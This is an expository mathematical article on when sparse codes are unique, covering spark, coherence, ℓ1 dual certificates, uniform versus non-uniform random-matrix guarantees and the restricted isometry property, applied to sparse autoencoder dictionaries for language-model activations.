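# Uniform and non-uniform guarantees for unique sparse decompositions

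## Sparse codes, uniqueness, and the order of "for every" and "with high probability"

A sparse decomposition writes a vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors taken from a much larger collection. Mathematicians and engineers developed much of the theory in the mid-2000s, under the name compressed sensing, to reconstruct a signal from far fewer measurements than it has coordinates. This is possible when most of the coordinates are zero. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have since used the same mathematics to try to write a network's internal state on a given input as a sum of a few "features" out of thousands of candidates. In both uses it matters whether the decomposition is unique, and many theorems guarantee that it is. Some hold for every sparse combination at once, some for most combinations, and some for a single combination fixed in advance while the collection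 itself is random. A correct proof of one kind of guarantee may therefore not establish another.

### Codes and activation vectors

The collection forms the columns of a matrix A with d rows and N columns, where N is larger than d. The matrix is the *dictionary*, and its columns a₁, …, a_N, each of length one, are the *atoms*. A *code* for a vector y is a list x of N coefficients with y = Ax = x₁a₁ + … + x_N a_N. The code is *k-sparse* if at most k of its entries are nonzero.

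A case with d = 3 and N = 4 is small enough to check by hand. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the three coordinate directions and let a₄ = (8/9, 4/9, 1/9), which also has length one. The vector y = (8, 5, 0) has the code (8, 5, 0, 0). Since 9a₄ = 8a₁ + 4a₂ + a₃, we can replace 8a₁ + 4a₂ with 9a₄ − a₃, which gives the code (0, 1, −1, 9). More generally, (8 − 8t, 5 − 4t, −t, 9t) is a code for y for every real number t. Such a family always exists when there are more atoms than dimensions, and sparsity might single out one member of it. It does in this case, because t = 0 gives two nonzero entries and every other t gives at least three.

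The *support* of a code is the set of positions with nonzero entries, the *signs* are the signs of those entries, and the *values* are their sizes. For the code (8, 5, 0, 0), the support is {1, 2}, the signs are both plus, and the values are 8 and 5. Theorems treat these parts differently, and some randomize one while leaving the others arbitrary.

In interpretability research, y is an *activation vector*: the list of d numbers that a layer of a network holds at one point in its input, for instance at one word of a text. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the hypothesis that each such vector is exactly a dictionary times a sparse, non-negative code whose entries measure how strongly concepts are present. The usual tool for finding such codes is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sparse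 codes and back. In its basic form, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set it out, an encoder multiplies y by a matrix, adds an offset and replaces negative results by zero. What comes out is the code x. A decoder then computes Ax + b, where b is a fixed offset, and training lowers the squared distance between this output and y plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of x. (Papers on SAEs mostly use the letter x for the activation vector itself, which is y here.)

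An SAE's output rarely equals the activation vector y. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly defines the task with an approximate sign, y ≈ Ax + b, and treats the columns of A as *candidate* feature directions. When applied to an SAE, a uniqueness theorem that assumes y = Ax exactly covers only the decoder's output minus b, and the difference between y and the output has no code.

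We evaluate the theorems at one realistic size, with dimension d = 768, N = 4096 atoms and k = 40 active atoms per vector. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists 768 as the dimension of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 8 of this model with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 atoms, aiming at 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 or 640 active atoms per vector. The names of the released models in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) show that the smallest width is exactly 2¹² = 4096. Forty active atoms is within the range of 20 to 200 where, according to Karvonen and colleagues, earlier work had found the most interpretable features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports on SAEs for the same model at comparable widths and sparsities.

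At this size, if the atoms span the space, each activation vector has a 3,328-dimensional family of codes (4096 − 768), nearly all of them dense. There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms out of 4096, and each choice spans a 40-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space. Together these subspaces have zero volume, so a vector picked without regard to the dictionary almost surely has no 40-sparse code. The claim that a network's activations have such codes is therefore a substantive hypothesis about the network, and the question of uniqueness arises only if it holds.

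### Three claims about one code

"The sparse decomposition of y is unique" can mean at least three things, and people often slide from one to another.

Uniqueness can mean that x is the only code for y with so few nonzero entries. This is *sparsest-code uniqueness*, a statement about A and x that involves no procedure for finding x. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, as Ayaz and Rauhut recall in *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices* (2010), so no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

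It can also mean that x is the only solution of *ℓ1 minimization*, the problem of finding a code for y whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. A computer can solve this problem efficiently, and much of compressed sensing consists of conditions under which the solution is the desired sparse code.

It can also mean that a particular algorithm, given y, outputs x. An SAE encoder is such an algorithm. It multiplies and thresholds once, without solving either of the two minimization problems for the given vector, even if its training penalized the sum of the entries. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) analyses the TopK variant, in which the encoder keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero.

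The four-atom dictionary is enough to pull the three claims apart. As a stand-in for a TopK encoder, take the rule "compute the inner product of y with every atom and keep the two atoms for which it is largest in absolute value". (Karvonen and colleagues start training with encoder and decoder as transposes of each other, which gives about this rule, and then let the two matrices drift apart.)

| Code x | Only code with so few entries? | Only ℓ1 minimizer? | Does the inner-product rule find the support? |
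|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 5, 0, 0) | yes | no: (0, 1, −1, 9) has sum 11 against 13 | no: it keeps a₄ and a₁ |
| (8, 4, 0, 0) | no: (0, 0, −1, 9) also has two | no: sum 10 against 12 | no: it keeps a₄ and a₁ |
| (8, −5, 0, 0) | yes | yes | yes |
| (8, −4, 0, 0) | yes | yes | no: it keeps a₁ and a₄ |

All four codes have the same support. Changing one value from 5 to 4 destroys sparsest-code uniqueness, because y then happens to lie where two planes spanned by atoms cross. The ℓ1 result stays the same under that change and flips only when the second sign flips. The inner-product rule depends on both values and signs. It succeeds on (8, −5, 0, 0) but fails on (8, −4, 0, 0), where the inner product with y has magnitude about 5.3 for a₄ and only 4 for a₂, so the rule selects a₄ instead of a₂.

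ℓ1 uniqueness does not imply sparsest-code uniqueness either. For y = (8, 5, 0) the code (0, 1, −1, 9) is the one and only ℓ1 minimizer, and it has three nonzero entries where two would do. So a proof that a given code is the unique ℓ1 solution is no proof that it is the sparsest.

The gap closes when the ℓ1 claim holds for *every* k-sparse code. If two different k-sparse codes gave the same y, each would have to be the unique ℓ1 minimizer for y, which is impossible. So ℓ1 success for all k-sparse codes implies that no two of them produce the same vector. Song and colleagues work with this last property. Peng and colleagues derive it from a condition on pairs of codes. The difference of two k-sparse codes has at most 2k nonzero entries, so if A maps no nonzero 2k-sparse vector to zero, two codes with the same y must coincide. They require somewhat more, that A shrinks no 2k-sparse vector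 by more than a fixed factor. This condition is part of their definition of a dictionary, so at this point they are assuming that the code is unique. The main theorems of both papers are about the uniqueness of the dictionary itself.

### When a code is the unique ℓ1 minimizer

For a given code and dictionary there is an exact answer. Let S be the support of x. Then x is the only ℓ1 minimizer for y = Ax if and only if

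- the atoms in S are linearly independent, and
- some vector h with d entries has inner product sign(xᵢ) with each atom aᵢ in S, and inner product strictly between −1 and 1 with every atom outside S.

Textbooks such as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) call h a *dual certificate*. Ayaz and Rauhut credit the "if" half to J.J. Fuchs and its extension to complex numbers to Joel Tropp. A lemma in *Quantitative Robust Uncertainty Principles and Optimally Sparse Decompositions* gives a converse for dictionaries with twice as many atoms as dimensions. Zhang, Yin and Cheng (2012) later proved the equivalence for general dictionaries in *Necessary and sufficient conditions of solution uniqueness in ℓ1 minimization* and extended it to several variants of the problem that tolerate noise.

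To prove the "if" half, let z be any other code for y. On S the inner products of h with the atoms are the signs of x, so the sum of the absolute values of x equals ⟨h, Ax⟩ = ⟨h, y⟩ = ⟨h, Az⟩, which is the sum of the terms zⱼ⟨h, aⱼ⟩. No term exceeds |zⱼ|, and a term with zⱼ nonzero and j outside S is strictly smaller than |zⱼ|. At least one such term exists, because otherwise x and z would both have all their nonzero entries in S, and they would be equal because the atoms of S are linearly independent. So z has a strictly larger sum of absolute values than x.

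For the converse, Zhang and colleagues first show that the atoms in S are independent. If they were dependent, one could move x slightly in either direction along the dependence without changing y or any sign. The sum of absolute values would change linearly along this line, so it would fail to increase in at least one direction, and x would not be the unique minimizer. Linear programming duality then gives an h whose inner products with the atoms are at most 1 in absolute value, and a small perturbation makes these absolute values strictly smaller than 1 outside S.

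In the four-atom dictionary, h = (1, −1, 0) satisfies the conditions for (8, −5, 0, 0) because it has the right signs on a₁ and a₂, and its inner products with a₃ and a₄ are 0 and 4/9. For (8, 5, 0, 0), the signs force h = (1, 1, c). The condition on a₃ requires c to lie between −1 and 1, but the condition on a₄ requires (12 + c)/9 < 1, which means c < −3. No c satisfies both.

This calculation doesn't use the values 8 and 5. *Testable uniqueness conditions for empirical assessment of undersampling levels* (2014), a paper on x-ray tomography, states more generally that whether ℓ1 minimization recovers a code depends on its sign pattern, not its magnitudes. One h therefore shows that ℓ1 minimization recovers every code with the same support and signs. Finding h for a particular code is a routine computation, and Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, first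 try the least-squares solution of the sign equations.

SAE codes have no negative entries, which makes uniqueness somewhat easier to guarantee. If competing codes must also be non-negative, the same proof works when the inner products outside S are below 1, however negative they are. The code (8, 5, 0, 0) then meets the condition with h = (1, 1, −4). In the family (8 − 8t, 5 − 4t, −t, 9t), the last two entries have opposite signs unless t = 0, which confirms that no non-negative competitor exists. Most of the classical theorems allow both signs, so their conditions can be stricter than necessary for SAEs.

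### What is random, and in which order

Write "success" for whichever of the three claims is at issue, for a code x under a dictionary A. Let x range over the k-sparse codes, let P_A stand for probability over a random draw of the dictionary, and P_x for probability over a random draw of the code. Three kinds of theorem then look deceptively alike:

- "For all": P_A(for all x: success) ≥ 1 − ε.
- "For each": for all x: P_A(success) ≥ 1 − ε.
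- "For most codes": with A fixed, P_x(success) ≥ 1 − ε.

Morgan and Nelson (2016), in *A note on reductions between compressed sensing guarantees*, state the "for all" and "for each" guarantees side by side. The "for all" guarantee is *uniform*, meaning that with high probability a single draw of the dictionary works for every sparse code. The "for each" guarantee is *non-uniform*, meaning that the code is fixed before the dictionary is drawn. Ayaz and Rauhut explain the difference in terms of the small set of matrices that always fails, which may change with the code x in a "for each" guarantee.

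In papers, the difference between a uniform and a non-uniform guarantee often depends on the order of the clauses. In their theorem for Gaussian matrices, Ayaz and Rauhut first fix a sparse vector x, then draw the matrix and conclude that, with probability at least 1 − ε, x is the unique ℓ1 minimizer. In another theorem on Gaussian matrices, Bandeira and colleagues draw the matrix first and state that, with high probability, a property holds "for any" x.

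A toy example shows how much the statements can differ. There are n dictionaries and n codes, and dictionary i works for every code except code i. If a dictionary is drawn uniformly at random, it fails for any given code with probability 1/n. With n equal to a million, the "for each" statement holds with ε = 0.000001. The "for most codes" statement holds equally well, since each dictionary works for all but one of the million codes. But the probability that the drawn dictionary works for all codes is zero, because every dictionary fails for one code. Someone who sees the dictionary before choosing the code can always produce a failure.

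Even if every dictionary succeeds on most codes, a particular code can still fail with certainty. For example, each of the n dictionaries might succeed on all n codes except code number 1.

The gap also occurs outside toy examples. Morgan and Nelson cite a case where vectors are only approximately sparse and the reconstruction error must be at most a constant times the error of the best k-sparse approximation, with both errors measured in Euclidean length. No recovery method can achieve this uniformly unless the number of measurements d is of the same order as N, while a "for each" guarantee needs d only of order k log N. At N = 4096 and k = 40, ignoring constants, the uniform guarantee needs thousands of measurements and the "for each" guarantee needs hundreds.

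### Getting from one statement to another

A "for all" guarantee implies the "for each" guarantee with the same ε, since a dictionary that works for every code works for the given one. The standard way to go in the other direction is the *union bound*, which gives a weaker guarantee. It states that the probability that at least one of M bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of M codes fails with probability at most ε, then all of them succeed with probability at least 1 − Mε. For the n-by-n example, this lower bound is 1 − n·(1/n) = 0, which is trivially true.

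The union bound works for ℓ1 minimization even though there are infinitely many k-sparse codes, because success depends only on the support and signs, and there are finitely many of those. With N = 4096 and k = 40, the 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports combine with 2⁴⁰ sign patterns into about 3.5 × 10¹⁰⁸ cases. Codes with fewer than 40 nonzero entries add no new cases, because a certificate h for a larger support can be shifted slightly so that its inner products with the surplus atoms drop below 1 in absolute value while the other conditions still hold. For the union bound to give a "for all" guarantee with failure probability 1 percent, each case may fail with probability at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹¹, which is far stricter than a 1 percent failure rate for one code. This may still be achievable, because failure probabilities for random matrices can fall exponentially in d, and at d = 768 the required probability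 is roughly e^(−d/3).

A far smaller union bound is enough for one fixed code. Bandeira and colleagues take the least-squares candidate for h, which depends only on the atoms in the support. In a Gaussian dictionary the other atoms are independent of h, so its inner product with each of them is Gaussian and has a small chance of reaching 1 in absolute value. The union bound runs over these other atoms, of which there are 4,056 at the common size. Moving from "for each" to "for all" by brute force raises this factor from 4,056 to 3.5 × 10¹⁰⁸. Better arguments for the uniform case use the fact that neighbouring supports tend to fail together.

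The second bridge leads from "for each" to "for most codes, under most dictionaries", and it is cheap. Choose any probability distribution over codes, before seeing the dictionary. For a dictionary A, let F(A) be the probability that a code drawn from this distribution fails under A. If each single code fails with probability at most ε over the draw of A, then the average of F(A) over dictionaries is at most ε too, since it makes no difference whether one averages over codes or dictionaries first. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, then gives

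P_A(F(A) ≥ t) ≤ ε/t

for every positive t. With ε = 0.0001 and t = 0.01, at least 99 percent of dictionaries succeed on more than 99 percent of codes. With ε = 0.01 and t = 0.1, the figures drop to 90 and 90. The number of possible codes does not enter, which is why the step costs so little, and the conclusion is correspondingly modest. It leaves open which codes are the exceptions for a given dictionary, and whether the dictionary at hand is among the good ones. It also presupposes that somebody drew the dictionary at random to begin with, whereas the decoder of an SAE comes out of training.

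The word "uniform" has two meanings here. A uniform guarantee holds for all codes at once, whereas a uniformly random support is drawn so that every set of k positions is equally likely. A theorem about such supports is normally a *non-uniform* guarantee, because it allows a small share of them to fail. Bandeira and colleagues use random supports to illustrate the success rate of ℓ1 minimization. They take codes of length 100, put the nonzero entries at positions chosen uniformly at random, draw a fresh Gaussian matrix each time, and repeat this 50 times for each combination of sparsity and number of measurements. The results show a sharp boundary between success and failure. The experiment estimates a probability over dictionary and code together, and 50 successes out of 50 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent. A uniform guarantee for codes with ten nonzero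 entries would have to cover all of the roughly 1.7 × 10¹³ possible supports under a single matrix.

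## Uniqueness for every sparse code: spark and coherence

A uniform guarantee need not involve probability. In 2003 David Donoho and Michael Elad, and also Rémi Gribonval and Morten Nielsen, proved that the *spark* of the dictionary A determines whether every k-sparse code is the unique sparsest code for its vector. The spark is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, or equivalently the number of nonzero entries in the sparsest nonzero vector u with Au = 0.

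In the four-atom dictionary from the previous section, A maps only the multiples of (8, 4, 1, −9) to zero. All four entries are nonzero, so the spark is 4.

### The spark theorem

Every k-sparse code is the unique sparsest code for its vector if and only if spark(A) > 2k.

The "if" half follows from the earlier subtraction argument. If two k-sparse codes give the same y, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and A maps it to zero. If the spark exceeds 2k, the difference must be zero, so the two codes are the same. Van den Berg and Friedlander (2009), in *Joint-sparse recovery from multiple measurements*, state this half for a single code, showing that a code with fewer than s/2 nonzero entries is the unique sparsest one, where s is the spark.

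For the converse, suppose the spark s is at most 2k. Then some vector u has s nonzero entries and satisfies Au = 0. We can split these entries into two groups whose sizes differ by at most one, so neither has more than k. Let x agree with u on the larger group and be zero elsewhere, and let z agree with −u on the smaller group and be zero elsewhere. Then Ax − Az = Au = 0, so x and z are different codes for the same vector, and z has no more nonzero entries than x. In the four-atom dictionary, this splits (8, 4, 1, −9) into the codes (8, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 9), the pair that violated uniqueness in the earlier table.

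The dictionary is fixed, and the guarantee covers every sparse code, whatever its support, signs and values. In the earlier notation, the guarantee is "for all x: success", without P_A or P_x in front. It therefore applies to a trained SAE decoder as much as to a Gaussian matrix, provided that we can establish the decoder's spark.

If the spark is 2k or less, some k-sparse code is not the unique sparsest code for its signal, but others may still be. For example, (8, 5, 0, 0) is the unique sparsest code for its signal even though k = 2 and the spark is only 4. A code with the same support can fail to be the unique sparsest only if its first value is exactly twice its second, so uniqueness holds for almost all values on that support.

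Uniqueness has a weaker requirement for non-negative codes, the kind that SAEs produce. If x and z are both non-negative, the positive entries of x − z lie in the support of x and the negative entries lie in the support of z. A can therefore map two distinct k-sparse non-negative codes to the same vector only if its null space contains a nonzero vector with at most k positive and at most k negative entries. The vector (8, 4, 1, −9) has three positive entries, so every non-negative 2-sparse code over the four atoms is unique among non-negative 2-sparse codes, although the spark theorem guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1.

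### A bound from pairs of atoms

Establishing the spark directly means examining sets of atoms, and no efficient method is known in general. The usual substitute is the *coherence* μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. It bounds the spark from below:

spark(A) ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

To see why, take a vector u with Au = 0 and s nonzero entries, where s is the spark, and let uᵢ be its largest entry in absolute value. The inner product of Au = 0 with the atom aᵢ gives uᵢ = −Σ uⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩, where the sum runs over the other s − 1 positions. Each term is at most μ|uᵢ| in absolute value, so |uᵢ| ≤ (s − 1)μ|uᵢ|, and dividing by |uᵢ| gives the bound. Combined with the spark theorem, it makes every k-sparse code the unique sparsest one whenever

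k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

The bound on the spark can be exact. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. Their coherence is 1/2, so the bound gives a spark of at least 3, and the spark is exactly 3 because the vectors sum to zero. Although no three directions in a plane are better spread, the code (1, 1, 1) and the all-zero code give the same vector.

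The same condition on k guarantees that ℓ1 minimization finds the code. Van den Berg and Friedlander credit the same two pairs of researchers with the theorem that ℓ1 minimization recovers all codes on a support S exactly when every nonzero u with Au = 0 has a smaller sum of absolute values on S than off it. Repeating the inner-product step for each position i gives |uᵢ| ≤ μ/(1 + μ) times the sum of all the absolute values. Any k positions then hold at most kμ/(1 + μ) of the total, which is below one half exactly when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. A large spark alone does not give this guarantee, because it forces u to have many nonzero entries but does not limit their relative sizes. A vector with 769 nonzero entries may have more than half of its total on forty of them.

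Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, a paper on learning dictionaries for language-model activations without an SAE, add that the condition also suffices for orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks one atom at a time and refits the values after each pick. The one-shot rule used earlier as a stand-in for an SAE encoder needs a stronger condition. An atom in the support has an inner product with y of at least m − (k − 1)μM in absolute value, where m and M are the smallest and largest absolute values of the nonzero entries in the code. For an atom outside the support, the inner product is at most kμM in absolute value. The rule therefore finds the correct support for all such codes if m/M > (2k − 1)μ, which requires the nonzero entries to be nearly equal in absolute value when k is close to the limit.

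### The Welch bound and the common size

How small can μ be? With more atoms than dimensions the atoms cannot all be orthogonal, and the *Welch bound* makes this quantitative:

μ ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1))).

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a short proof of a more general version of the bound. For a dictionary, the N × N matrix of inner products AᵀA has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to N. At most d of them are nonzero, so their squares sum to at least N²/d. This sum also equals the sum of all squared inner products, which is at most N + N(N − 1)μ². Rearranging gives the bound. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* identifies the dictionaries that reach it as equiangular tight frames, in which every pair of atoms has the same absolute inner product and the atoms cover all directions evenly.

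At d = 768 and N = 4096, the Welch bound is √(3328/3,144,960) ≈ 0.0325. Even a dictionary that met this bound would satisfy the coherence condition only for k < (1 + 30.7)/2 ≈ 15.9, so the condition cannot guarantee uniqueness beyond k = 15. A guarantee at k = 40 would need a coherence below 1/79 ≈ 0.0127, which the Welch bound allows for 4096 atoms only if d is at least 2,474. Using fewer active atoms would help, but changing the total number of atoms hardly matters. Increasing it to 16,384 lowers the limit on k from 15 to 14. When N is much larger than d, the limit is about √d/2. The one-shot rule would be safe at k = 15 only if the smallest value were more than 94 percent of the largest.

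The spark gives a very different answer. Any 769 vectors in 768 dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most 769. It equals 769 when the atoms are in *general position*, meaning here that every 768 of them are independent. A Gaussian dictionary has this property with probability one. With a spark of 769, uniqueness holds for all k up to 384, almost ten times the number in use. However, Donoho and Tanner (2005) note in *Counting Faces of Randomly-Projected Polytopes When the Projection Radically Lowers Dimension* that finding the code generally means going through the k-element subsets of atoms. There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ of these at k = 40.

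| Dictionary with d = 768, N = 4096 | Coherence | Largest k from coherence | Spark | Largest k from spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal case, Welch bound reached | 0.0325 | 15 | at least 32 | at least 15 |
| Typical Gaussian draw | about 0.19 | 3 | 769 | 384 |
| General position, one pair at inner product 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 769 | 384 |
| One atom an exact copy of another | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the Gaussian row, two random directions in 768 dimensions have an inner product of typical size 1/√768 ≈ 0.036, but the largest among the 8.4 million pairs is a little over five times that. So even for a dictionary with the best possible spark, the coherence test usually guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 3.

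The gap arises because coherence keeps only the largest of 8.4 million inner products, which are easy to compute. The proof then assumes the worst case, in which all the atoms in a dependent set overlap by this maximum and their contributions add up. The spark depends on the actual dependencies, but confirming directly that it exceeds 80 would require checking about 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 atoms. Valentin and colleagues therefore call coherence a "blunt instrument" and point to the restricted isometry property, which concerns whole sets of atoms, as a finer measure.

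One can also design a dictionary to have a large spark. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, fixes before training which D coordinates of each atom may be nonzero. The theorem requires that any s ≤ 2k atoms together touch at least (1 − ε)Ds different coordinates, and that 2β²ε < 1, where β is 1 if every atom spreads its weight evenly over its D coordinates and larger otherwise. Under these conditions, A maps no nonzero 2k-sparse vector to zero, which is the spark condition. At the common size, 80 atoms have only 768 coordinates to touch, so D can be at most 19. Checking the condition for a given pattern is again NP-hard, and Mendoza-Smith uses the theorem to motivate the design without claiming that the trained SAEs satisfy it.

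### Nearly parallel atoms

If even one pair of atoms has an inner product of 1/3 or more, meaning the angle between them is at most about 70 degrees, the coherence test is limited to k = 1 for every code, including those that use neither atom. The spark can stay at 769 however close the two atoms come, and drops to 2 only when they coincide.

Neither reaction helps much in practice. At an inner product of 0.99, the difference between the two atoms has length √0.02 ≈ 0.14, so replacing one by the other, with coefficient c, changes the reconstruction by only 0.14c. If the SAE's reconstruction error is larger than this, it barely distinguishes the two codes, even though at most one of them can be exact for any given y. Requiring non-negative coefficients doesn't rule out this swap, because the near-dependency has one positive and one negative entry.

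ℓ1 minimization has a further difficulty when a code uses the two atoms with opposite signs. The certificate h must then have inner product 1 with one atom and −1 with the other, so it must have length at least 2/0.14 ≈ 14, and keeping its inner products with the other 4,094 atoms below 1 becomes hard. SAE codes never combine atoms with opposite signs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which trains SAEs built on matching pursuit, argues that a dictionary can afford closely aligned atoms if they are never active on the same input. That takes care of such combinations, but one atom can still stand in for the other.

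Some learned dictionaries appear to contain such pairs. Valentin and colleagues computed, for each of 4096 atoms learned from the activations of Gemma-2-2B, the largest inner product with any other atom. For dictionaries from their own method, they report a spike of atoms with a value close to 1, and higher coherence at smaller k. They also plot SAEs trained by Karvonen and colleagues on the same problem, but mention the spike only for their own method. In both kinds of dictionary, they report that a nested training scheme, which uses groups of atoms of increasing size, lowers coherence. Because Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound limits the coherence test to k = 36 at most. Two of the three sparsities they trained at (20, 40 and 80) exceed that limit, regardless of the coherence they measured.

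The evidence for SAEs themselves is mostly qualitative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists duplicated features among the known failures of SAEs and recommends using the inner products of decoder columns to find them. It also describes *absorption*, in which the atom for a specific concept takes over part of the direction of a more general one. For example, an atom for the word "short" may include some of the "starts with S" direction. If the specific and general directions were orthogonal and the atom combined them equally, its inner product with the general atom would be 0.71. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) also reports high coherence in SAEs, but it measures coherence by the mean of the squared inner products, which doesn't show whether a few pairs have much larger inner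 products than the rest.

Borobia and colleagues show that the mean squared inner product can be as small as possible even when the spark is only 2, as in a dictionary made of several copies of one orthonormal basis. One of the released SAEs they measured, for Pythia-160M, has the common size of 768 dimensions and 5.3 times as many atoms. Even with the best linear readout, its mean squared interference between features is 6.7 percent above the theoretical minimum. This implies a lower bound of 0.0336 on its coherence, only slightly above the Welch bound, but the actual coherence may be far higher. All 24 SAE decoders they examined lie further above the minimum than random dictionaries of the same shape, so results about random dictionaries may not carry over to trained ones.

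Miller and colleagues tried to remove the overlap through training. They fine-tuned an SAE with 65,536 atoms and k = 20 on Gemma 2 2B while penalizing the squared inner products, then fixed its decoder and adapted the language model around it. The overlap fell as the penalty grew. Barez and colleagues conclude that activations in such a model have a unique feature representation. The model's activations at that layer are decoder outputs, so the assumption of an exact code holds, but the coherence theorem also requires each of the 2.1 billion pairs of atoms to have an inner product below 1/39 ≈ 0.0256. The Welch bound at this size is 0.0205, and a random dictionary would have a coherence of about 0.13. Penalizing the sum of squares doesn't limit each pair's inner product, as the copied basis shows. If the atoms are in general position, the spark theorem gives uniqueness for every k up to 1,152,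 even without the penalty. The penalty may still make competing codes easier to tell apart when the fit is inexact.

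## One fixed code or all codes under a random matrix: Candès, Romberg and Tao, and the restricted isometry property

The coherence condition guarantees recovery only for k up to about √d/2. The spark condition guarantees a unique code for much larger k but gives no efficient way to find it. In 2004, three papers written within about six months showed that ℓ1 minimization can exceed the square-root limit when the matrix is random. The June paper proves recovery for one signal fixed before the measurements are drawn, while the December paper proves that a single matrix works for every sparse signal.

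### A signal fixed before the draw

In *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, Candès, Romberg and Tao (2004) study a signal x of length N with k nonzero entries, when an instrument records only some of its Fourier coefficients. The full Fourier matrix has N rows, one per frequency. A consists of the rows for the recorded frequencies, so d is the number of measurements. The atoms are the columns of the Fourier matrix, shortened to these d rows.

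In their theorem the signal comes first, with any support and any values. A random draw then includes each of the N frequencies independently with probability d/N, which makes d the expected number. If

k ≤ α(M) · d / log N, with α(M) ≈ 1/(29.6(M + 1)),

then x is the unique ℓ1 minimizer with probability at least 1 − O(N^(−M)). M is a free parameter that trades sparsity against certainty. The probability runs over the frequencies alone. An adversary may pick the worst possible signal, provided that the choice comes before the draw, so this is a "for each" guarantee.

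For fixed M, the permitted k grows like d/log N instead of √d, but the constants are weak. With d = 768, N = 4096 and M = 1, the condition is k ≤ 1.56, so it covers only one active atom. For k = 40 it would require about 19,700 frequencies, but there are only 4,096. Candès and colleagues got much better results in their experiments, recovering the signal more than 90 percent of the time when k was at most d/8, which is 96 for d = 768.

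They also give a counterexample that shows why it matters whether the signal is chosen before or after the frequencies. Let N be a perfect square, such as 4096 = 64², and let x be a comb that equals 1 at every 64th position and 0 elsewhere. Its Fourier transform is nonzero only at the 64 frequencies that are multiples of 64. If the recorded frequencies miss all of these, every measurement is zero and no method can distinguish the comb from the zero signal. At the common size this happens with probability 0.8125⁶⁴, or about 1.7 in a million. A comb chosen in advance will therefore almost never give all-zero measurements, but someone who sees the frequencies first can check whether they miss a comb and choose that comb if they do.

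The comb exists because 4096 is not prime. For prime N, Candès, Romberg and Tao prove that with any set of d frequencies, no two signals with at most d/2 nonzero entries have the same measurements. This guarantee is uniform and does not involve probability. Shortening the signal from 4096 to 4093, a prime, would guarantee uniqueness up to k = 384 for every choice of 768 frequencies. But the proof gives no useful bound on how close the atoms come to being linearly dependent, so it doesn't help with noisy data.

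### The restricted isometry property

Candès and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced a number that measures this closeness. The restricted isometry constant δ_s of a matrix A is the smallest δ for which

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖² for every s-sparse x,

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. A small δ_s means that any s atoms behave almost like perpendicular unit vectors. For unit-length atoms δ₂ is exactly the coherence, since two atoms with inner product μ combine, with coefficients of total squared size 1, to squared lengths between 1 − μ and 1 + μ.

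If δ_{2k} < 1, every k-sparse code is unique among k-sparse codes, by the subtraction argument behind the spark theorem. For two k-sparse codes x and z with Ax = Az,

(1 − δ_{2k})‖x − z‖² ≤ ‖A(x − z)‖² = 0,

so x = z. The argument now carries a number, and so it extends to inexact codes. Suppose that x and z each reconstruct y only to within ε, meaning ‖y − Ax‖ ≤ ε and ‖y − Az‖ ≤ ε. Then ‖A(x − z)‖ ≤ 2ε by the triangle inequality, and therefore

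‖x − z‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ_{2k}).

This bound suits SAEs better than the exact statement does, because SAEs reconstruct y only approximately. But it limits the distance between two codes, and only indirectly the difference between their supports. Suppose an SAE leaves a tenth of the squared length of y unexplained, so ε² = 0.1‖y‖². Even in the ideal case δ_{2k} = 0, the bound then allows ‖x − z‖² to reach 0.4‖y‖². If forty equal entries account for the explained part, each has a squared size of 0.0225‖y‖², and exchanging one active atom for another moves the code by a squared distance of 0.045‖y‖². The bound would therefore permit a competing code that exchanges eight of the forty atoms. Only an entry larger than 2ε/√(1 − δ_{2k}) is certain to be nonzero in every competing code.

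Neither argument uses the upper inequality. Multiplying A by a positive constant changes δ_{2k} but not which codes A maps to the same signal, and if the spark exceeds 2k, a small enough constant brings δ_{2k} below 1. So for uniqueness alone, requiring δ_{2k} < 1 guarantees nothing beyond what a spark greater than 2k already does. The restricted isometry property also gives the noisy bound and a condition under which ℓ1 minimization finds the code.

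### From each support to all supports

Candès and Tao show that ℓ1 minimization recovers every k-sparse code if δ_k + δ_{2k} + δ_{3k} < 1 (their actual condition is slightly weaker). The proof constructs the dual certificate h for an arbitrary support and sign pattern, starting from the least-squares solution of the sign equations. The restricted isometry property bounds the sum of squares of that solution's inner products with any k atoms outside the support, so at most k outside atoms can have an inner product above a certain size. A correction vector cancels those inner products without changing the ones on the support, but it may make up to k others too large. Further corrections cancel these, and the sizes shrink geometrically, so the series converges to a valid h.

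No probability enters this theorem. Once a matrix satisfies the condition, anyone may inspect it and then choose the code.

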